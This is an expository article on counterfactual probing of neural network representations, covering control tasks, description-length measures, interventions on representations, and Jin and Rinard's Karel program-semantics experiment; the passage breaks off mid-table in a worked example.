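# Counterfactual probing of neural network representations

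## What probe accuracy measures and why it needs a control

Counterfactual probing is a family of methods for finding out what a neural network's internal activations encode about its input. It grew out of ordinary probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some fact about the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from the activations. The classifier may predict the fact well because the network has already computed it, or because the classifier has learned to compute it from other information in the activations. Counterfactual probing tries to distinguish these cases by comparing the real activations with activations in which the fact is different or absent. Researchers first tried simpler controls, most of which used random labels or untrained networks.

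### Representations and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, combines them using learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. At every layer, a language model holds one such list for each word or word fragment (a token), often hundreds or thousands of numbers long. This list is the token's representation at that layer, which many papers call an embedding. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's output, and any information the representations come to carry is a by-product.

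A probe is a classifier that takes a representation h and predicts a property of the input. To build one, a researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as a corpus in which annotators have marked each word's part of speech, then runs them through the network and stores the representations at a chosen layer. The researcher then trains the probe to give high probability to the correct labels, keeping the network's weights fixed. The score is usually the probe's accuracy on examples not used in training.

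A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where Ah + b gives each possible label a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, and softmax turns these sums into probabilities. For a yes-or-no property, this amounts to finding one direction in the space of representations and measuring how far each h lies along it. A multi-layer probe, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), adds at least one hidden layer. With one hidden layer, it computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g replaces negative numbers with zero.

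Suppose one direction in h records whether a sentence's subject is plural, and another records whether its verb is. A linear probe can read either one, but it can't use them to tell whether the subject and verb agree. They agree when both are plural or neither is, and no weighted sum of the two values separates those cases from the rest. A probe with a few hidden units can separate them, so it will predict agreement almost perfectly even if the network never computed it.

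### Two explanations for a high score

In that example, the multi-layer probe works out the property from other information in the representation, which is called recomputation. In an extreme case, the representation only identifies the word. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, measured how much a probe could learn from such a representation. In their English data, a word's part of speech carries 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A probe given only each word's identity reduced this to 0.64 bits, and a probe on BERT, a widely studied language model, reduced it to 0.23. The first probe removed more than four-fifths of the uncertainty without a language model because most words have one usual part of speech, which a probe can learn.

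Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves its input without loss, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task the researcher sets. High accuracy is then evidence about the probe and the labels as much as about the network.

One early control was to probe an untrained network. Its random weights cannot have learned any grammar, so accuracy on its representations gives a baseline, which turns out to be high. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, took ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers on top of a layer of word embeddings, and replaced all the weights above the embeddings with random ones. A probe for part of speech reached 95.7% on the randomised network, against 97.8% on the first layer of the trained one. On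 the embeddings alone it reached 91.3%, so the random layers evidently pass along information about neighbouring words that a probe can use.

In a similar comparison by Hewitt and Liang, a multi-layer probe for parts of speech was marginally more accurate on an untrained network (97.1%) than on ELMo's second layer (97.0%). The probe may reach this accuracy in a different way on the untrained network, where it can identify individual words more easily, so the result doesn't show that ELMo's second layer learned nothing about parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman had already found in 2018 that trained networks did clearly better than untrained ones when the probe had less training data, which suggests that the untrained network's score depended on having many examples.

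### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang tested the probe itself with a control task, which keeps the inputs and the set of possible answers but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. The new tags are unrelated to how the words are used, so a probe can score well only by recognising each word from its representation and remembering its tag. Its expected accuracy is at most the share of test tokens whose words also occurred in training, plus chance on the rest.

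Control-task selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang obtained these percentages on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control-task accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
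| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Accuracy on real tags barely distinguishes these probes. The large MLP beats the linear probe by a tenth of a point on real tags but by more than twenty points on meaningless ones, so its small advantage on real tags may come from memorization. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely lowers accuracy on the real task, which suggests that the usual sizes were far larger than necessary. With dropout, the method researchers most often used to constrain probes, the MLP's selectivity (its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on meaningless ones) was still only 4.1 points.

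The choice of probe is less clear on a harder task. When predicting each word's grammatical head, the MLP probe reached 92.3% accuracy and the simpler bilinear probe reached 89.0%, but the MLP scored 93.0% on the matching control task, so its selectivity was slightly negative. Hewitt and Liang do not conclude that the simpler probe is right, because the representation may encode some information about sentence structure in a form that a bilinear function cannot extract.

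Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. A linear probe is more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and earlier researchers had taken such differences to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes on that layer exploit it.

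### Description length

Selectivity depends on the size of the probe and on how the researcher trains it. Voita and Titov wanted a measure that did not need this tuning, so they borrowed one from data compression. In their setup, a sender has the representations and their labels, and a receiver has only the representations. If both had the same trained probe, the sender could transmit each label in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The better the probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits they take. But the receiver does not have the probe, so the message length must also account for it.

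The variational code counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights that need little precision. The online code never sends the weights. The sender transmits a small first block of labels using log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. The sender and receiver both train a probe on that block and use it to encode and decode the next one, then retrain on everything so far and repeat until the data ends. The total is short when a probe can learn the property from a few examples.

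On ELMo's first layer, probe accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones. The description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits with the variational code, and 96 and 515 with the online code. On the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the description length was still longer for random tags (267 kilobits) than for real ones (163). Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on that layer, and the two tasks were in the wrong order in eight of them when ranked by accuracy and in none when ranked by description length. The gap between the trained network and the randomised one was also wider in description length (209 kilobits against 273) than in accuracy.

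Description length is a better measure than accuracy, and it reflects the effort a probe needs to reach its score. However, it does not identify what the probe extracts. If a property follows by a simple rule from features that are easy to read, the probe can recompute it with little effort, and the description length will be short.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues thought the whole effort to restrain probes was based on a confusion. In their argument, T is the property, S is the sentence and R is the representation.

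1. The information that R carries about T is the mutual information I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R): the uncertainty about the property beforehand, minus the uncertainty that remains once R is known.
2. A probe's average loss (its cross-entropy) can never fall below H(T | R), and it exceeds that value by however far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so a researcher should use the best probe available, however complex.
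3. The network computes R from S. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no function of S can carry more information about T than S does. Hence I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
4. Suppose that different sentences always produce different representations. This is a mild assumption if one ignores rounding, since there are only countably many sentences and the space of real vectors is far larger. Then the sentence is in principle recoverable from its representations, nothing has been lost, and the two quantities are equal.

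Asking whether a representation contains a property is therefore the wrong question for an unlimited probe, because we already know that the representation contains as much information about the property as the sentence does. The same is true of an untrained network, as long as it gives different inputs different representations. A perfect probe would measure a fact about English, namely how much a sentence reveals about the property. On this view, a probe that learns the task has also found the property encoded in the representation, and Pimentel and colleagues call Hewitt and Liang's choice between the two "a false dichotomy". They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, when knowing a language plainly involves memory.

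The proof is sound, but experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show its limits. In theory, BERT's representations must carry at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. Yet in six of the eleven languages tested, the estimate was lower for BERT, although only very slightly in one of them. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the required functions from finite data. Real probes are limited in what they can extract, and so are the network's later layers, which have to use the information in whatever form it takes.

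Pimentel and colleagues themselves grant the main point of this reply, which is that a network makes a property easier to extract. They add that ease of extraction still needs a proper definition, and that the number of layers in a probe cannot provide one, since a single hidden layer with enough units can represent any function on a bounded range. Description length is one candidate. Mutual information limits how far the labels can be compressed, and the extra description length due to the probe reflects how hard it is to reach that limit. A claim that a layer encodes a property should therefore state which class of probes can extract it and with how much data.

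### Random labels measure the representation too

Control tasks rest on the idea that only the probe can learn random labels, so that control accuracy measures the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran into a case where this fails. They replaced the external classifier with a prompt. The question goes to GPT-2, an early generative language model, as text, preceded by a trained prefix of up to 200 artificial tokens, and the network's own next-token prediction serves as the answer. The network's weights do not change. They compared this method with an MLP and a linear probe, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with all its parameters reset at random:

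| Method | Real tags, trained | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, trained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |

Prompting is the most trustworthy of the three by the untrained-network test but the least trustworthy by the control-task test. On the reset network, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself. Its selectivity in the control-task test is 19.80, compared with 40.81 for the linear probe.

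The last two columns explain the contradiction. Every method is less accurate on random tags with the untrained network than with the trained one, and prompting's accuracy drops by far the most. How well a probe learns arbitrary labels depends on how easily it can recognise words from the representation, and training changes that. Li and colleagues suggest that prompting is a special case because the prefix interacts with the network's computation at every layer, whereas an ordinary probe sits on top of the network. But accuracy also drops for ordinary probes. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, so comparing selectivities across networks or layers needs the same care as comparing accuracies.

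Researchers who use an untrained network as a baseline must choose which parts to reset. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and got 95.7%, while Li and colleagues reset everything and got 47.89% with an MLP. The networks and training regimes also differ, but readers should still check what was reset in any "untrained baseline".

### Encoded and used

A property is encoded in a representation if a probe of a stated class can read it from there, and it is used if the network's output depends on it. Probe accuracy is evidence only that a property is encoded, even when the probe passes all its controls. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that probes could decode linguistic properties from models whose training task did not need them. To show that a network uses a property, a researcher has to intervene on the representation and observe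 the effect on the output.

A probe can recover information that a model's output does not reflect. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small open language models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families could count how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were spread evenly over one, two and three, and the models were right about a third of the time, which is close to guessing. Linear probes on the representation of the word's last token recovered the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, including on questions that the model got wrong. The percentages are not strictly comparable, since the probes also saw words without the letter, but the models' outputs still mostly did not reflect the count that the probes could read. The paper also identified components in the last layers that suppressed the correct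 answer.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. They treat probing as a way to establish that information is present and to generate hypotheses, and they consider it a misuse to claim from a probe alone that the model relies on that information. A representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

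### Label shuffling in 2026

Researchers are still expected to run control tasks, and Barez and colleagues put reporting them first in their list of standards for probing studies. Researchers now tailor the randomisation to the shortcut they are worried about.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. They copied single representations from this written reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question at once. Some copies made the second run produce the right answer and most did not. A linear probe then had to predict which would work. The obvious shortcut is position, because representations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, and a probe could do fairly well just by estimating how far along each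 one came. So Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls around position:

- The origin control gives every representation at a given position the same random label, keeping the overall success rate.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the representations at each position, so that every position keeps its true success rate while the link to individual questions is broken.

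Probe performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen failure. Chance is 0.5. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probe averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks, the origin control 0.615 and the within-position control 0.552. Position alone therefore explains little of the result. On one task with Qwen 2.5 7B, the real probe failed, scoring only 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

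In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) probed video-language models for whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed to answer a question. They report two controls alongside each of their nine main scores. One shuffles the labels within groups, and the other probes the raw visual input before any layer of the language model has processed it. The shuffled scores range from 0.484 to 0.578, while the real probes score between 0.722 and 0.985. On one dataset, the real probe scores 0.874, the raw-input probe 0.654 and the shuffled control 0.496. Part of the real probe's score on that dataset can therefore be obtained from the raw input alone, which the shuffled control would not have revealed.

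A stricter shuffle can make an apparent finding disappear. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tried to match snapshots of separately trained networks that would react alike if someone disturbed their training. Fifteen descriptors of the networks' internals seemed to improve the matching by 16.1% over two measurements, weight size and loss. Truong then shuffled only the part of the descriptors that those two measurements could not predict. The improvement was at least as large in 30% of these shuffles. This was a small study of a matching task on a single toy problem, but a baseline that scrambles everything is easy to beat in probing too.

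Datta and colleagues reject control tasks for their letter-counting probes. They split the data so that no word in the test set occurs in training, which means a probe cannot succeed by memorising word-to-count pairs. They add that a linear probe has little capacity for memorising. They are right about memorisation, and the case is stronger than they make it. With no shared words, every probe would score at chance on a random-label task, so selectivity would be uninformative for all of them. But the split does not exclude recomputation. Language models break long words into fragments, and fragments can recur in new words. A linear probe that could read which fragments a word contains might learn a count for each and add them up, which would also work on words that were not in the training set.

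### What random labels cannot test

Random labels also can't show whether a probe reads off a property that the network encoded or recomputes it from other features. Hewitt and Liang found apparent recomputation in their probes' mistakes. The MLP often labelled singular proper nouns ending in -s as plural, as with "Systems" in the name of a company, and the linear probe did so much less. They guess that the MLP detected signs of plurality and signs of a proper noun separately and combined the two. Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the example, that one should trust the MLP because it makes fewer errors overall. The combination was noticeable only because it sometimes gave wrong answers. On the many plural names where it gives the right answer, it is indistinguishable from reading off an encoded property.

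A control task could not have detected this recomputation. Once the tags are random, an ending in -s no longer helps predict a word's tag, and neither does any other feature that words share. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the best remaining strategy is a lookup table that gives unfamiliar words the most common tag. Such a table needs an entry for every word in the vocabulary, whereas combining two features may take only a handful of weights. A small probe can therefore do badly on the control task, which gives it high selectivity, and still recompute the property by combining features. Randomising the labels removes the structure from which the probe might have computed the real ones. A comparison that can detect recomputation has to keep that structure and change either the rule that generates the labels or the property itself.

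## Choosing which counterfactual to build

To be testable, a claim that a network encodes a property must specify the property, the layer and token position, the kind of input, and the class of probes that should be able to read the property there. For example, one could claim that when the verb in an English sentence is blanked out, a linear probe can use BERT's eighth-layer representation of the blank to tell whether the subject is singular or plural. A further claim might be that BERT uses this information to fill in the verb. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly argues that whether networks encode properties as directions in representation space is a well-defined question only once a researcher specifies such details.

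### Four hypotheses behind a high score

Suppose that a probe for the subject's number does very well on held-out sentences. At least four hypotheses could explain this:

- The network encodes the property in readable form. Some direction in the representation records whether the subject is plural, and the probe has found it.
- The probe recomputes the property. The representation records the number of every noun and which noun is the subject, and the probe combines the two.
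- The probe reads a correlated property. The subject is often the noun closest to the verb, so a probe that reads the closest noun's number will usually be right.
- The probe has memorised its training data, and the same words recur in the held-out sentences.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) groups recomputation, correlation and memorisation together as ways a probe can recover a property that the network never encoded. They are worth separating because they predict different results when a researcher changes something.

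A probe can do much of the work of computing a property itself. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of captioning systems in which engineers train a language model on top of a frozen image network. Formally, the language model is a probe and the caption is the property it predicts. But however good the captions are, the language model is clearly the part that has learned to write English.

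Correlated properties are harder to notice. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, discusses probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained on a LLaMA model to sort true statements from false ones. Accuracy ranged from 72.2% to 97.3%, but it fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases below chance, as expected if a probe ignored the "not" and responded to the rest of the sentence. Yetman replies that such a probe still shows that the activations carry some information about truth, if only indirectly. That is correct, but it is much weaker than the claim that the network encodes truth.

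Even when an encoding is readable, the network may have done little to produce it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, say that a network has learned an encoding only if no equally simple function can extract the property directly from the input. An encoding can easily fail this condition. For example, counts of which words occur together already contain rough linear encodings of gender and geography, so a network that takes such counts as input could pass these encodings along without learning them. An encoding can also be unremarkable because of the training task, as when a network trained to predict sentiment encodes sentiment.

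### What it takes to represent a property

In machine learning, any vector of activations counts as a representation. Philosophers often reserve the word for a state that stands for something and guides behaviour because it does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property, with a test for each:

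- Information: the activations carry information about the property. Finding a probe that predicts it well is enough to show this.
- Use: the network uses that information in its task. If so, making the property harder to decode while leaving other properties alone should make the output worse.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property. If they are wrong for some input, changing them to encode the true value should make the output better.

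Harding imagines that BERT has wrongly classified "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects this is because BERT encodes "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing the representation to encode "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to count as a representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman leaves out misrepresentation because a failure can come from how an accurate representation is used, as when a driver consistently gets lost by holding an accurate map the wrong way round. This is a fair objection to making misrepresentation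 part of the definition, but the criterion is still valuable as a test. A careless edit can easily make a network's output worse but is unlikely to correct a mistake.

A probe that recomputes a property can predict it well, so the information condition, which both accounts share, does not rule out recomputation. Yetman partly addresses this problem by preferring small probes, arguing that the network's later layers could learn any function that a small probe can. This argument shows that the network could use the information, but not that it does.

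### The choices

A researcher must first decide what to change. There are three options, and each holds something different fixed:

- Changing the rule that generates the labels leaves every input and representation as it was. A new probe then learns the new labels. Control tasks, with their random labels, are the simplest version.
- Changing the input, for instance from "boy" to "boys", and running the network again keeps the weights fixed. The new representation is one that the network really produces, but everything else that depends on the edited word changes too.
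- Changing the representation itself keeps the input and all earlier layers fixed. In principle the edit can change one property and no other, but the result may be a vector that the network would never produce.

Harding raises two problems with changing the input. Pairs of inputs that differ in exactly one property are hard to find outside simple cases. The network may also misrepresent the new input, so how it handles that input may not show how it would have handled the original had it encoded the property correctly.

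A researcher who edits the representation can remove the property or alter it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal result of each. After a perfect removal, a probe would give every value of the property the same probability, and after a perfect alteration, it would give the new value a probability of one. If BERT relies on the subject's number to fill the blank in "the boy with the keys ___ the door", removing that number should make "lock" and "locks" about equally probable, while altering it to plural should make BERT predict "lock". The prediction for alteration is more specific. Any heavy damage to the representation might make the two verbs equally probable, but it would not reliably favour the plural after one edit and the singular after the opposite one. In the BERT experiments of Canby and colleagues, every alteration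 method was also more complete and more reliable than the removal methods at every layer.

After editing the representations, the researcher can apply the original probe to them, which shows what that probe depended on, or train a new probe on them, which shows what a probe could still learn. Finally, the researcher chooses whether to measure the edit's effect on a probe, which gives evidence about what the representations encode, or on the network's output, which gives evidence about what information the network uses.

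Most of the probing literature uses "counterfactual" slightly loosely, to cover both counterfactuals and interventions. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) notes that in Judea Pearl's theory of causation, a counterfactual requires running the same system again under the same randomness. Replacing one vector with another is, strictly, an intervention.

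### A worked example

Let a and b be independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let the property be their product, z = ab. Then z is +1 when a and b are equal and −1 when they differ.

Suppose first that the representation is h = (a, b). A linear probe computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts the label from its sign. Getting both cases where a and b agree right requires w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. Getting both cases where they differ right requires w₁ − w₂ + c < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, which gives c < 0. So no linear rule can get all four cases right. The rule −a + b + 1 gets three, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. A linear probe trained in the usual way, by minimizing cross-entropy, may not reach even that, because the loss is lowest when the probe gives both labels a probability of one half for every input.

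A multi-layer probe with two hidden units can compute g(a + b) + g(−a − b) − 1, where g replaces negative numbers with zero. This equals |a + b| − 1, which is +1 when a and b agree and −1 when they differ. The probe therefore always gives the correct product of a and b, even though the network never computed it.

Now suppose the network did compute ab, so that h = (a, b, ab). Both probes can score 100%. The linear probe must read the third coordinate to do so. The multi-layer probe can do so either by reading that coordinate or by computing |a + b| − 1 from the first two, as before.

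There are two ways to edit the third coordinate, deleting it (setting it to zero) or flipping its sign, and two ways to treat the probe. The table gives accuracy on the original labels for each combination:

| Edit and probe | Linear probe | MLP that read the third coordinate | MLP that recomputed from a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, refit | at most 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete, freeze | 50% | 50% | 100% |
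| Flip, refit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flip, freeze | 0% | 0% | 100% |

After deletion, the representation holds the same information as (a, b), so a new linear probe is back to at most 75%. This shows that the third coordinate held the only copy of the product that a linear probe could read. A new multi-layer probe still scores 100%, which shows that the product can be recomputed from a and b, but not whether the old probe was recomputing it. Refitting after a flip doesn't help, because a linear probe can recover its accuracy by reversing the sign of one weight.

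Flipping the third coordinate while keeping the probe frozen does distinguish the two multi-layer probes. The flip reverses every answer from the probe that reads that coordinate and none from the probe that recomputes its value from a and b.

Real probes may do some of both. Suppose a probe's score is a weighted average, with weight α on the third coordinate and 1 − α on |a + b| − 1. Flipping the third coordinate changes the score from ab to (1 − 2α)ab. With α = 0.4, no answers reverse, but the score shrinks to a fifth of its size. A researcher who counted only reversed answers would wrongly conclude that the probe did not use the third coordinate, so the results should also include the change in the probe's confidence.

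No input could produce the vector (a, b, −ab). Editing the input avoids this problem but doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of multi-layer probe. If b changes in the input, the network produces (a, −b, −ab), and both kinds of probe reverse their answers. When a property follows from others, keeping the counterfactual realistic conflicts with telling the probes apart, because the property can't change by itself in any real input.

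Something similar happened with Othello-GPT, a small network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Yetman recounts that the first researchers probed for whether each square was black, white or empty, and only non-linear probes succeeded. Nanda and colleagues later probed for whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe succeeded. A piece's colour follows from whose piece it is and whose turn it is, much as z follows from a and b, so the non-linear probes were probably combining ownership and turn.

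### What each design can separate

The same reasoning extends to the other hypotheses. A probe that has memorised its data, or that reads a correlated property which the edit leaves alone, will also keep its answers when the third coordinate flips. The table assumes that each edit changes only what the researcher intended:

| Design | What stays fixed | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
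|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, new probe | Inputs and representations | Rules out memorisation if the new probe fails | Readable encoding, recomputation or correlation |
| Equally difficult label rule, new probe | Inputs and representations | Readable encoding from recomputation and memorisation | Whether the probe reads the property or a correlate |
| Edited input, frozen probe | Network and probe | Correlation and memorisation from the other two | Readable encoding or recomputation |
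| Removal, refitted probe | Input and class of probe | Readable encoding from the other three, if accuracy falls | All four, if accuracy stays high |
| Alteration, frozen probe | Input, probe and other properties | Readable encoding from the other three | Which of the other three is true |
| Removal or alteration, network's output | Input, later layers and other properties | Use from lack of use | How the probe reached its score |

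The label-rule design needs a probe with limited capacity or data. Suppose the representation is (a, b, c, ab), where c is a third independent value. The products ab and ac are equally hard to compute from a, b and c, but the network has stored only ab. A linear probe can score 100% on ab and at most 75% on ac. An MLP with enough data would score 100% on both.

Some hypotheses need to be tested with two counterfactuals, one that changes the input and one that edits the encoded property. If a probe's predictions change under the first but not the second, the property is probably being recomputed, though the probe may instead be reading a second copy that the edit missed.

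A test of use can fail to find an effect for several reasons. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a representation in two parts, where one part encodes the state of the world and the later layers use only the other. In the toy example, the network would store ab but compute its output only from a. Flipping the third coordinate would change the linear probe's predictions but not the output, correctly showing that the network doesn't use the stored product. But Yetman warns that an unchanged output doesn't prove that a mechanism is unused, because a network may have two mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Disabling one then leaves the output unchanged, even if both were active.

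### Avoiding a circular test

The coordinate to flip is obvious in the toy example, but in a real network the researcher first has to find where the property is represented, usually with a probe. Testing the counterfactual on that same probe is circular.

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) trained probes to predict a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT's representations. They then chose a different structure and adjusted the representation in small steps, following the gradient of the probe's error, until the probe's prediction moved towards the chosen structure. The probe's output changes "by design", as they put it, so the change is not evidence about BERT.

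The toy example shows how misleading such a change can be. When a = b = 1, the representation is (1, 1, 1). Following the gradient of the multi-layer probe that computes |a + b| − 1 to reduce its score lowers the first two coordinates equally and leaves the third unchanged. At (0.4, 0.4, 1) the score is −0.2, so the probe's answer has reversed, but the third coordinate still encodes +1. The same edit would also reverse the probe's answer on a network that stored only a and b.

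Removal can be circular too. If a researcher deletes the direction that a linear probe reads, the probe gives the same output for every input, whatever role that direction plays in the network.

Evidence has to come from something that the researcher did not use to build the edit. Tucker and colleagues used the network's output. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing word is "were" if the woman saw both of them falling, and "was" if "the dog was falling" is a separate clause. If BERT uses the structure that the probe reads, changing that structure should shift its prediction between the two verbs. The researchers found evidence of this in the standard BERT model but not in a version fine-tuned to answer questions, although their probes had performed well on both. They suggest that when an edit changes only the probe's output, the probe may be parsing the sentence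 itself. Because they checked the edits against the network's output, they could also use two- and three-layer probes without assuming that these probes only read structure already in the representation.

An independent probe can check an edit, but training it on separate data does not make it independent enough. If the probe used to make the edit and the probe used to check it both rely on the number of the noun closest to the verb, editing that number will change both probes' outputs. Canby and colleagues therefore train their checking probes on sentences chosen so that the subject's number and the closest noun's number are unrelated.

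Another reason Harding asks for more than one probe is that nobody knows how the later layers decode a property, and each successful probe is only a guess at it. An edit should therefore change the answers of every successful probe that could plausibly resemble those layers, or in practice a sample of them. Suppose that a network stores the product of a and b twice, as (a, b, ab, ab), that a probe reads the third coordinate, and that the later layers read the fourth. Flipping the third coordinate would reverse the probe's answers but leave the network's output unchanged, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network does not use the property. A second probe that happened to read the fourth coordinate would reveal the mistake.

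Khorasani and colleagues build the edit without a probe, because a probe's boundary between singular and plural may not match the one the network uses. They follow the gradient of the network's own output, moving the representation so that, for example, "are" becomes more likely and "is" less likely. At the last layer, the direction of the edit is the difference between the network's output weights for the two words, so it is the same for every sentence, whatever the subject. Because the edit is built to change the verb, a changed verb is not evidence that the edit also changed the encoded number of the subject. That evidence has to come from a probe.

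## Changing the rule that generates the labels

The least invasive counterfactual changes only the rule that produces the labels and leaves the network and its representations unchanged. It works well for properties that an explicit rule determines from the input, because a researcher can write a different rule and recompute every label. Computer programs are well suited to this method. Jin (2024), in *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language*, argues that programming languages allow more controlled experiments than most text because they clearly separate a program's form from what happens when it runs.

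### A robot on a grid

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses a simplified version of Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s in which a program steers a robot around a grid. The grids are eight by eight, and the language has five commands: move forward one square (unless an obstacle blocks the way), turn right, turn left, put down a marker, and pick one up. There are no loops or conditions, so every command produces exactly one new state.

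To make each training example, they generated a random program of six to ten commands and ran it on five random starting grids. The example consists of the five starting grids and the five resulting grids, followed by the program, all as text. They trained a 350-million-parameter language model from scratch on 500,000 such examples, using ordinary next-token prediction. The model learned to write programs from examples of their inputs and outputs. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote for new examples turned all five starting grids into the right final grids.

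Jin and Rinard asked whether the model's representations encode the intermediate grids, which the training text never shows. They ran each program the model wrote and, after every command, recorded the robot's direction, its position relative to where it started, and whether it was facing an obstacle. They then trained probes to predict these facts from the model's representation, averaged over all layers, at the point where it produced the command. One probe was linear, one had a hidden layer of 256 units, and one added a second hidden layer of 1,024 units.

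The score, called semantic content, is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. For example, for states one command into a program, the largest probe predicted the direction correctly 89.1% of the time, the position 93.3% and the obstacle 79.5%, for a score of 87.1. Over all states, the linear probe scored 63.2, the probe with one hidden layer 79.1 and the probe with two 82.3.

The design limits the possibility that the model memorised such states during training. Every training program has at least six commands, so the training text never shows the result of running only one to five. The largest probe nevertheless predicted the robot's direction after one to five commands with 86.8% to 89.1% accuracy, and did worse at seven commands (84.3%) and eight (75.0%). The linear probe's accuracy on direction peaked at six commands, the shortest length in the training data, and Jin and Rinard accept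 this as a sign that the model recalls some of its training examples.

### The syntactic record

A more serious objection is that the probe, rather than the network, might trace the commands. The representation could contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probe could learn to work through the list from thousands of correctly labelled states. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. It is a case of recomputation, since the probe would work out the meaning from text that the network only stores.

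Random labels cannot test the hypothesis, because they leave the probe no rule to apply.

Jin and Rinard instead kept the programs and gave the commands new meanings:

| Command in the text | Original meaning | "Flip" meaning | "Adversarial" meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
| putMarker | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
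| turnRight | turn right | turn left | move |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| move | move | move | turn left |

The trained model writes its programs as before, and the researchers store its representations. They then run the same programs from the same starting grids under the new meanings, which produces a new sequence of states. They train a new probe to predict these new states from the stored representations, and compare its score with that of a probe trained to predict the original states.

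Take a robot that starts facing north on an empty grid, and write its position as squares east and squares north of the start. The program turnRight, move, turnLeft then yields these labels:

| After the command | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| turnRight | (0, 0), east | (0, 0), west | (0, 1), north |
| move | (1, 0), east | (−1, 0), west | (0, 1), west |
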